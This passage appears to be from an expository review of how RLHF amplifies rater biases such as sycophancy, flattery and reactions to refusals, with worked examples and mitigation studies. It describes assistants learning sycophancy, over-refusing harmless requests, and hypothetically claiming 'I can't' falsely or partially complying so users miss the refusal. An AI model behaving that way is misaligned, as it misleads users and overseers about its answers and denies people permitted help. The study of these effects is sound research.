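*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that the trained assistant also inherits the biases of its starting model, because the formula multiplies the old probabilities instead of replacing them. An assistant that flattered 1% of the time before training would reach 7% at β = 0.1, and one that never flattered before training would still not flatter afterward.

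These figures describe an ideal case in which the reward model fits the votes exactly and training runs until it finds the best solution. Real training only approaches this, and developers often stop well before that point. The value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it. In one of their experiments β was 0.02, at which the formula would put flattery above 99.9%, but that is not a forecast for any real assistant.

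The example also assumes that flattering and plain answers are equally good. Individual answers can vary in quality without changing the result, provided that both kinds vary in the same way. But if plain answers were better by 0.20 in quality, that would cancel the gap in favor of flattery, and training would not change how often the model flatters. Raters might also tire of compliments as they became more common, but a reward model trained on older votes wouldn't reflect that change.

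Trained models also don't always concentrate on a few favoured kinds of answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can be more varied than their target, depending on the model and dataset. I would therefore trust the direction of the effect in the worked example more than its percentages.

### Why more raters don't help

Asking several people about each pair and keeping only the majority verdict makes the bias worse. If five independent raters each choose the flattering answer 55% of the time, the majority chooses it about 59% of the time. This rises to 69% with 25 raters and 84% with 101. A reward model trained on the verdicts of five raters would learn a gap of 0.38 instead of 0.20, and flattery in the worked example would reach 92% at β = 0.1 instead of 65%. Recording the five votes separately avoids this increase, but the flattering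 answer still gets 55% of the votes.

Collecting more labels measures a bias more precisely but does not remove it. With 100 votes on equally good answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a 55% to 45% split could easily be chance. With 10,000 votes, the margin is about 1 point, and a reward model can reliably learn the bias.

Unbiased noise, by contrast, weakens the better answer's lead without reversing it. Suppose attentive raters choose the better of two answers 70% of the time, but every rater clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs. The better answer then gets 66% of the votes, and a majority of five raters picks it 78% of the time. When two answers are equally good, random clicks split evenly on average, however many people vote.

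Some evidence suggests that annotators share a leaning that, unlike such noise, doesn't average out. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites research in which annotators favoured text to which a language model assigned a higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. More preference data would not remove this preference for conventional wording, because even a perfectly estimated reward would include it.

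### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of growth occurs. They studied agreement with a user's false belief, but their first result holds for any behaviour. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let w = exp(r/β) be the weight that training gives the answer. Then

change in the rate of the behaviour = Cov(g, w) / E[w]

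Here E[w] is the average weight of the starting model's answers, and Cov(g, w) is the covariance, which is positive when answers showing the behaviour tend to have higher weights. In the flattery example with β = 0.1, flattering answers have 7.4 times the weight of plain ones. If plain answers have a weight of 1, the average weight is 2.29 and the covariance is 1.03. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives 0.45, the rise from 20% to 65%.

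When training is weak, the behaviour grows if answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap.

Under stronger training, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief half the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, but the tenth is superb and scores 3. Agreement has the higher average score, so weak training (β = 2) raises it from 50% to 55%. Strong training (β = 0.5) favors the superb corrections so heavily that agreement falls to 15%. Rare flattering answers with very high scores could instead make strong training increase agreement.

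For the bias to grow, the starting model must also be inconsistent. If the model almost always corrects a particular false belief, there are hardly any answers agreeing with that belief for training to reinforce.

Whether biased raters produce a reward gap depends directly only on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds of a vote for agreement, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of that vote, and average the results. If a Bradley–Terry model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the mean reward gap. If raters favor agreement 55% of the time on every pair, the average is 0.20, as before.

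A few cases in which raters firmly reject flattery can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. Suppose the agreeing answer gets 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. It gets 54% of the votes overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak training would reduce agreement.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, for instance if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap is still positive if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the model's average error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 1 percentage point, a bias of 0.20 guarantees a gap of at least 0.09. If the average error is 2 points, this guarantee no longer holds.

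The mathematics doesn't depend on why raters lean toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an agreeing answer may feel more supportive, which would often be an attitude effect, or that the rater may share the user's false belief, which is an ordinary mistake. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that labels from people who wrote the request themselves produce more sycophantic assistants than labels from independent raters, because someone whose request contains a mistake usually believes it.

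### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human preferences, then scored the answers.

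The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The different instructions may also have changed the style of the answers. Agreeing answers might have sounded more encouraging or more confident, and the researchers didn't control for length or emotional tone.

A second experiment used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As N increased, the chosen answer agreed more often on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. This result wasn't guaranteed, because the answers came from a different language model from the one used to measure the gap, although the same reward model scored the answers in both cases.

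With best-of-N sampling, the size of a bias can matter little. In the poem example, the answers are equal except for the compliment, so the assistant flatters unless all N drafts are plain. If each of ten drafts has a 20% chance of including the compliment, the assistant flatters 89% of the time, whether raters preferred the compliment 55% or 51% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after RLHF and found more sycophancy afterwards. None of these experiments traced a reward model's preference back to its raters, so they are better evidence of how a reward gap affects training than of where the gap comes from.

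### A penalty for agreement

If a reward gap makes agreement grow, subtracting the right amount from the reward of agreeing answers should stop it. Shapira and colleagues derived that amount for prompts in which the user is wrong. In the notation used here, where their β is 1/β, it is

λ = max( 0, β × ln(W₁/W₀) )

W₁ is the average weight, exp(r/β), of the agreeing answers, and W₀ is the average weight of the corrections. If the corrections already have the higher weight, the penalty is zero. In the worked example, W₁/W₀ for flattery is 7.4, so the penalty is 0.1 × 2.0, or 0.20. That penalty cancels the reward gap and returns flattery to 20%.

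Many cruder penalties would also stop agreement from growing. Shapira and colleagues proved that this one changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible, measured by the same distance the KL penalty uses. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also describe a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average.

They did not train an assistant with the penalty, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. To apply the penalty, a developer would need to detect both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees. Agreement can be implicit, and an assistant trained with the penalty might learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. The penalty would also only keep agreement from growing, leaving in place what Yang and colleagues found in models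 before preference training began.

Penalising one behaviour can encourage another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised long answers during training, the answers became shorter, but the assistant also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the length penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed about the same as before training. Penalising agreement could also have side effects, such as more compliments to soften corrections.

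### Refusals and apologies

The covariance formula also applies to refusals, but in the opposite direction. Suppose a refusal and a compliant answer are equally good, but raters choose the refusal only 45% of the time. With β = 0.1, an assistant that refused 20% of such requests before training would refuse about 3% afterwards.

Training could also change how an assistant explains its refusals, though no one appears to have tested this. If raters blame "I won't" more than "I can't", as the Path Model predicts, they might choose "I can't" in 55% of otherwise equal pairs. The figures for flattery would then apply here too, so an assistant that gave inability as its reason in 20% of refusals would come to give it in 65% or 93%, whether or not that was the real reason.

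The agreement penalty is harder to apply to refusals. Researchers can test agreement on questions with known answers, but people often disagree about whether a refusal is warranted. A rule that kept refusals at their starting rate would also stop training from removing the unwarranted ones. Developers may add safety labels from raters who prefer refusals of harmful requests, as in PKU-SafeRLHF, so the combined data could favour or penalise a given refusal. The finding that reward models favoured agreement on 30% to 40% of prompts does not measure how the combined data treats refusals.

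It isn't even known whether training makes apologies more or less common, because raters seldom choose between an answer with an apology and one without. The reward model may then score apologies by what it learned from other examples, such as unpopular refusals that begin "I'm sorry". If the starting model already apologises for nearly all its mistakes, training can't raise that rate much.

### Whether reward models exaggerate their data

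An ideal reward model reproduces the raters' bias exactly, and only the later training amplifies it. Real reward models may exaggerate or weaken the bias before that training begins. Most of the evidence concerns style, which is easier to vary in experiments than resentment or gratitude.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately biased a preference dataset. They removed every answer containing a list, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without one. A reward model trained only on the remaining data chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, it did so 77.5% of the time. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

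A reward model can therefore learn a preference from very few examples if they are consistent. The planted pairs all showed the same preference and no other pairs contradicted them, whereas raters who favor compliments 55% of the time also supply many examples of the opposite choice.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people more directly. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one answer in a pair was structured, for example as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and showed the resulting pairs to people and to four reward models trained on the full dataset.

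The reward models chose jargon and vague answers much more often than people did, and their choices differed from the majority's on more than half of those pairs. They chose structured answers about as often as people did. They chose sycophantic answers no more often than people on average, and possibly less often, although their choices still differed from the majority's on about 41% of individual pairs. So these reward models exaggerated some human leanings, but not the one toward sycophancy, which is the closest to gratitude. The comparison with the training labels is indirect because the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the original raters.

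General-purpose language models used as judges did exaggerate sycophancy, choosing the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using feedback from explicit rules or AI models, which could avoid inheriting raters' biases. But the judges' results suggest that replacing raters with a language model could introduce more sycophancy than it removes.

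Newer reward models still favour agreement in some cases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including four of the strongest available, on questions that each could answer correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. Three shared a training pipeline but started from different language models. Their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%, so raters' choices alone can't explain the differences.

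Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models were on average 22.6% less accurate at picking the correct answer when it began with a hedge. Several newer models were biased against long answers, the reverse of the usual bias. Their developers had curated the data to stop the models from rewarding length, and the models now sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

### Growth in trained assistants

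To see whether their planted biases reached the assistant, Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to label an assistant's own answers, then trained it on the resulting preferences. The assistant used more bold text and lists after training, even with the reward model that had received no planted pairs. The increase was larger when the assistant kept producing new answers for the reward model to score during training. This gave it repeated chances to find which answers scored well, and changing the format is easier than improving the content.

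The farewells in Meta's chatbot are an example from a live product. The odds of a farewell roughly quadrupled in the version that gave hearts the most weight, but farewells were still uncommon because they had been so rare to begin with.

Yang and colleagues found much less growth in the open models they tested. Where preference training raised sycophancy, it did so by an average of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 45 points in the worked example at β = 0.1. The preferred answers in their data leaned toward agreement, so a bias in the labels doesn't always produce a large change in the assistant. The reward gap may have been small on the tested questions, or training may have stopped long before reaching the ideal solution.

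## Collecting and correcting feedback to limit the bias

When raters vote against refusals, a developer can't tell from the votes alone whether to correct the votes. If the refusals were bad answers, changing the labels would make the assistant worse. Finding out requires experiments that keep an answer's merits the same and change only what might provoke resentment or gratitude. Researchers have run parts of several such experiments, mostly for other purposes.

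### The same refusal in different words

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a newspaper article behind a paywall. Researchers could write two refusals, "I won't open articles behind a paywall" and "I can't open articles behind a paywall", and show them to separate groups of raters. Both groups would compare the refusal with the same competing answer, such as a guess based on the headline. If the "won't" version won 20% of its comparisons and the "can't" version 30%, the difference on the Bradley–Terry scale would be

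ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.54

Neither version gives the user a summary, so most of this gap would probably come from raters' attitudes toward the assistant. Some of it could come from a real difference in usefulness, because a user who reads "I can't" also learns that rewording the request is pointless. Asking raters whether they would try again would show how differently they had read the two refusals.

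*You Shouldn't Have Asked* provides a scheme for writing such versions. It separates the stated reason for a refusal from its other parts, such as an apology, criticism of the request or an offer of something else, so researchers can change only the reason. According to the paper, a claim of inability places responsibility on the assistant, an ethical objection places it on the user, and citing a rule places it on an outside authority. A third version of the paywall refusal ("My guidelines don't let me open it") could therefore test whether raters blame the company instead of the assistant.

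The closest experiment used a robot. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues showed 97 people videos in which someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee. The requests were wrong and also difficult for the robot, so it had two honest reasons to decline. Each participant saw three requests and chose the best of four refusals for each. Every refusal began "I cannot do that". One gave no reason, and the others added a moral reason, the robot's chance of failing, or both.

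Participants chose the moral reason alone 132 times out of 291, inability alone 13 times, both reasons 126 times, and neither 20 times. One participant wrote that the robot's ability to throw things "should not be the decisive factor".

So people don't always prefer "can't" to "won't". The result still fits the Path Model, in which people assign little blame for a refusal if they accept the reason. Participants thought even the mildest requests to the robot were fairly wrong, and they hadn't made any of the requests themselves. Preference labels can involve a different case, in which the assistant declines someone's reasonable request.

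Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) examined chatbot refusals in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, with one study on technical limits and another on policy restrictions. Participants found brief refusals without a reason most frustrating and generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else. The requests differed between the two studies as well as the refusals, so comparing "can't" with "won't" across them would raise the same problem as in Pasch's Arena data.

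### Matched compliments and apologies

For flattery, Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to a matched test. They had a language model rewrite an answer to make it more sycophantic, then rewrite that version to remove the sycophancy. Comparing the two rewritten versions avoids differences that come from the rewriting itself. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, which suggests that they had no overall preference for or against sycophancy.

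The test was too small to rule out a modest preference for flattering answers. Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers counted the majority verdict. If each person had a 55% chance of choosing the flattering answer, it would win about 57 of the 100 verdicts, which is within the margin of error of an even split. With one person judging each pair, a test would need about 780 independent votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference. Even a preference that small is worth detecting, because training can amplify it.

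The sycophantic answers also combined praise with agreement. One included the line "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and described the question as insightful. The raters hadn't asked the questions, so the compliments weren't meant for them. A better test of gratitude would add only a compliment and show it to the person being praised.

The nearest test of apologies again involves a robot. In an experiment by van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 60 people played a cooperative game with a humanoid robot that blamed either itself or the human player when they failed. People evaluated the robot more positively when it blamed itself. The experiment had four versions, with about 15 people in each if the groups were equal, and participants rated the robot, not an answer it had given.

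### Who rates, when they rate and how they feel

Comparing the person involved with bystanders, as suggested earlier for quarrels, would also work for refusals. Suppose requesters penalise "won't" by 0.54 compared with "can't", and bystanders penalise it by 0.10. The remaining 0.44 would come from being the requester, and the reason could be resentment or knowledge that the bystanders lack.

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) shows that it is practical to collect ratings of the same conversations from both the participants and three outside annotators. But the study was about writing style, and the annotators were told to imagine that they were the users. A test of resentment might need the opposite instruction, because annotators who imagine being refused may feel some indignation too.

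Delaying the rating is another option, since anger often fades. Researchers could randomly assign some users to rate an answer immediately and others to rate it the next day. No published study of chatbot ratings appears to have done this. A simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading, because the delayed group would also have had time to discover whether the answer was any good. Measuring the gap in ratings between "won't" and "can't" at both times would be more informative. If the gap shrinks overnight, fading resentment is a plausible explanation.

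Researchers could also measure anger directly and estimate how much of the effect of wording passes through it. This is called mediation analysis, and in its simplest form

total effect = direct effect + (effect of wording on anger × effect of anger on rating)

If the wording "won't" raises anger by 1 point compared with "can't", and each point of anger lowers the rating by 0.3, then anger explains 0.3 points of the difference in ratings. The effect of anger on ratings is hard to estimate because researchers can randomly assign the wording but not the anger. A rater may be angry because the answer was useless, in which case the low rating reflects the quality of the answer.

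Immediately after each answer, Zheng and colleagues asked participants how frustrated they were. They defined frustration as feeling blocked, disappointed or annoyed, but a person can be disappointed without resenting anyone. To distinguish disappointment from resentment, researchers would need to ask separately whether the answer was disappointing and whether it was insulting or showed distrust.

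They should ask the raters themselves these questions, because observers can miss anger. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of emotions in customer service, outside annotators sometimes labelled a message neutral when the participant had reported annoyance. Of all messages with at least one of those two labels, 11.7% had both. However, asking about anger before the rating might make raters more aware of it, and asking afterwards might prompt them to justify their rating. Randomizing the order would show whether it matters.

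### Narrower questions and better instructions

Developers can change how they collect feedback before these experiments are done. For example, they can ask raters about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, as PKU-SafeRLHF does. A rater annoyed by a refusal can then give it a low score for helpfulness, which it may deserve, and still mark it as the safer answer. The developer decides afterwards how much each score should count.

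Asking raters narrower questions may improve labels only slightly. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate true and false answers for both accuracy and satisfaction on five-point scales. True answers scored 0.82 points higher than false ones for accuracy and 0.75 points higher for satisfaction, so the accuracy ratings separated them only slightly better.

The accuracy ratings also depended on the rater's need for cognitive closure, which is a preference for definite answers and a dislike of uncertainty. Nahar and colleagues found an accuracy gap of 0.93 points for people low in this trait and 0.72 for people high in it. Those high in it also gave worse overall evaluations to systems that refused. A rater's general attitude to uncertainty can therefore still affect the label when the question is about accuracy. Similarly, the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more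 errors in assertive answers even though their task was to find them.

Raters can't judge the accuracy of a refusal that makes no factual claim. Developers could instead ask them whether the assistant should answer the request, before showing them any response, so that the refusal's tone can't influence their judgment.

Another option is to ask annotators to explain their choices in writing. Some annotators for Community Alignment did this, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of their explanations with the features their method had found in the same pairs. The method had not used the explanations, yet 60.4% of them matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features. The explanations therefore contain information about what annotators noticed. They are weaker evidence of motive, because people often struggle to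 explain their own choices and may not want to write that a chatbot offended them.

Having to write a reason might also make raters more careful, since Malle and colleagues theorize that the need to justify blame makes people base it on facts. Researchers could test this by asking a random subset of raters for reasons and comparing their labels with those of the other raters. Any benefit would have to be worth the extra time, and users of a live product are unlikely to write a paragraph after every answer.

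Moving the rating outside the conversation is meant to reduce politeness, but Heyselaar's replication found no difference between ratings of a computer given on the machine itself and those given on another. An outside rater would also have no personal stake in the request, but may not know what the user needed and might reward a polished answer that doesn't solve the user's problem.

Instructions could tell raters what the assistant can do. A rater who knows it has no access to live prices has less reason to dismiss "I can't check today's price" as an excuse. Dandekar and colleagues' driving experiment suggests that beliefs about ability can affect preferences, but no one appears to have tested such instructions with chatbot raters. Zheng and colleagues found that how well an answer matched expectations explained more of the variation in ratings than any other factor. Changing what raters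 expect might therefore have a large effect, though people who disliked an answer may have been more inclined to say it wasn't what they expected.

Developers can also change the mix of examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of annotators and checking the balance of the data before training. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Giving more weight to pairs in which the user is wrong would provide more examples of useful disagreement, as long as raters preferred the disagreement in those pairs.

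### Reversing votes against refusals

Developers can change biased labels they have already collected. Movva and colleagues selected the Arena pairs in which their refusal feature was strongest, where voters had typically preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. They reversed up to 1,000 of these votes, trained a small reward model on the altered data and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

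With the original labels, the reward model chose the right answer to only 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Reversing 1,000 votes raised this to 46.2%, which is still less than half. Changes in its results in other areas, including math and following instructions, were within the margin of error.

Reversing a vote has a much stronger effect than deleting it. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between a refusal and a compliant answer, and the refusal wins 100. Deleting half of the 900 votes against the refusal leaves it with 100 wins out of 550, or 18%, so the reward model still learns to score refusals lower. Reversing the same 450 votes gives the refusal 550 wins out of 1,000, so the reward model learns to score refusals slightly higher than compliant answers.

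Relabelling also affects public rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena ratings with reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the Elo scale, a model with a 112-point lead is expected to win about 66% of comparisons that don't end in a tie. A ranking corrected in this way no longer reflects what visitors preferred, but it may be a better guide for developers choosing a model to deploy.

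Relabelling replaces the users' judgement with the developer's. This is easy to defend when someone asked how to commit a crime, but harder when someone asked for a joke. Many of the ethical refusals in Pasch's study were responses to similarly low-stakes requests, so a developer who reversed every vote against an ethical refusal would probably overrule people who had good reason to complain, and train the assistant to repeat unwarranted refusals.

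Movva and colleagues limited this risk by choosing the pairs where the feature was strongest and by reading examples. But good results in math and instruction following don't show whether a reward model has started to favour refusing harmless requests, as WildReward did when Peng and colleagues corrected complaints about justified refusals.

A more careful method would have raters read only the request and say whether an assistant should decline it. The developer would reverse a user's vote only if most raters said the assistant should decline, and would otherwise keep it. The raters' own views about what is harmful would still affect the result, but they wouldn't be reacting to the tone of a refusal or to losing something they wanted.

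### Retraining on matched pairs

Developers can also add new labels without changing the existing ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They created pairs in which one answer exaggerated one of these features, labelled that answer as worse, and trained reward models further on these pairs.

After the additional training, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average difference between how often people and reward models chose the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and overall performance on the RewardBench benchmark held up. The disagreement and difference figures are averages over all five features, so they don't show how much the method helped with sycophancy. They also suggest that the method corrected overall rates better than individual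 choices.

Adding too many of these pairs could overcorrect the bias. Suppose the answer with a compliment wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons between equally good answers. Adding 100 pairs in which the plain answer wins would make the totals equal, and the reward model would learn no preference. Adding 300 instead would leave the answer with a compliment with 550 wins out of 1,300, or 42%. In the ideal case with β = 0.1, training would then cut compliments from 20% of answers to about 1%.

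If a compliment makes no difference to an answer's merit, always labelling the plain answer better is wrong too. Developers could label half of the matched pairs in each direction, which would teach the reward model to score the two versions equally. This would reduce the preference for compliments without reversing it, however many pairs they added. Someone would still have to decide that the compliment has no value, and a beginner who shares a first poem may reasonably want some encouragement.

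### Giving suspect labels less weight

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a method that keeps every label but reduces the influence of those that look biased. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that a person's choice reflects a bias. The label then gets a weight, w:

w = σ(k(θ − D))

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w[r(A) − r(B)])

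Here θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with a 20% chance of being biased gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. When w is close to zero, the predicted probability stays near 50% whatever the scores are, so the label has little effect on them. The judge assesses the choice rather than the question, so the label of a person who avoids a common mistake on a tricky question still counts fully.

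The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first information they receive. They simulated biased raters by labelling the wrong answer as preferred in a fixed share of cases. The table shows how often models gave the correct answer after training on a dataset of about 29,000 questions.

| Labels favouring the biased answer | Correct with equal weights | Correct with adjusted weights |
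|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 75% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 83% | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the same model answered 42.4% of questions correctly. With equal weights, training on labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four almost eliminated correct answers. With adjusted weights, the model improved even though most of its labels were wrong.

The method depends on the judge recognising the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the weighted model beat the equally weighted one by more than 80 percentage points. For the four biases where the judge was little better than chance, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts there.

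An attitude effect would be much harder for a judge to recognise. The experiment's questions had known answers, whereas a vote against a refusal looks the same whether the voter resented the refusal or found it unhelpful. The judge could also be biased. GPT-4o rated ethical refusals more leniently than Arena voters did, so it might treat many reasonable votes against such refusals as suspect.

The paper acknowledges that letting a language model reinterpret people's explicit choices risks paternalism. It defends the method by arguing that psychologists have studied these biases in long-running experiments. This defence is weaker for resentment and gratitude toward chatbots, which don't yet have comparable evidence behind them.

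### Rewards built from written criteria

Instead of correcting one overall score, developers can build the reward from separate criteria. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a language model to turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how Claude should behave, into 329 criteria. These include overstating certainty, helping with harmful acts and giving feedback that is too harsh. The experiments used 89 of them. A language model scores an answer on each criterion, x, and the reward is a weighted sum:

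r(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + … + w₈₉x₈₉(A)

Gaebler and colleagues estimated the initial weights from rankings by the same AI models they planned to train. Since each criterion has a defined meaning, a developer can see when a weight has the wrong sign. For example, a positive weight on sycophancy means the reward encourages it. The developer can then require that weight to be negative, even if the rankings produce a positive one.

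Sycophancy is hard to identify from a single answer, because an assistant may agree with a user who is right. So the researchers compared each answer with new answers to the same request after removing the user's opinion from it. In the flatmate example, the comparison request would describe the dirty dishes but leave out the claim of spite. If the assistant blames the flatmate only when the user does, the answer gets a higher sycophancy score.

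The initial weights rewarded sycophancy. After Gaebler and colleagues penalised it, the trained models' answers depended much less on users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of training. In a separate experiment with gender-biased preference labels, ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while those based on criteria reproduced much less of it.

A reward of this kind has no criterion for whether the rater felt snubbed, so that feeling can't affect it directly. But if developers estimated the weights from human votes, voters who resent refusals could still inflate the weight on fulfilling the request. This could matter in practice, because when Gaebler and colleagues increased that weight, the models became both more helpful and more harmful.

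Badly chosen criteria can also introduce a bias that raters didn't have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a large collection of values for 20 that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with instructions that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with instructions that suppressed it.

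The increase was modest, and the researchers had looked for values that would cause trouble. Values chosen at random produced both increases and decreases. But a developer could easily choose supportiveness or empathy for good reasons, without intending to reward agreement. Separate criteria for acknowledging feelings and endorsing claims might reduce this problem.

### Corrections that move the bias elsewhere

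After any correction to a reward, training can still reinforce whatever else scores well. Lamparth and colleagues call this problem reward bias substitution. For example, the assistant became overconfident after they penalized long answers. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked.

The problem is difficult to catch because developers usually test a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers. Training then leads the assistant to write different answers, some of which exploit weaknesses that hardly appear in the fixed set. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated only on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or made the assistant worse, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. In their survey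 of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had removed the bias rather than moved it.

They recommend testing the answers the trained assistant writes, and measuring correctness together with several possible biases, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models. This requires much more work than scoring a reward model on a benchmark, because the developer has to train or sample from an assistant each time. The agreement penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues would need the same kind of test.

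A correction aimed at resentment could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer finds that users dislike "I won't" and lowers the score of responses that say it. The assistant might learn to say "I can't" when it could have helped, or to comply partially, which participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred to open refusals. Users might then complain less because they no longer realised the assistant had refused. To detect this, the developer would have to check whether the stated reasons were true and whether users could tell what was missing, as well as count how often the assistant said "I won't".
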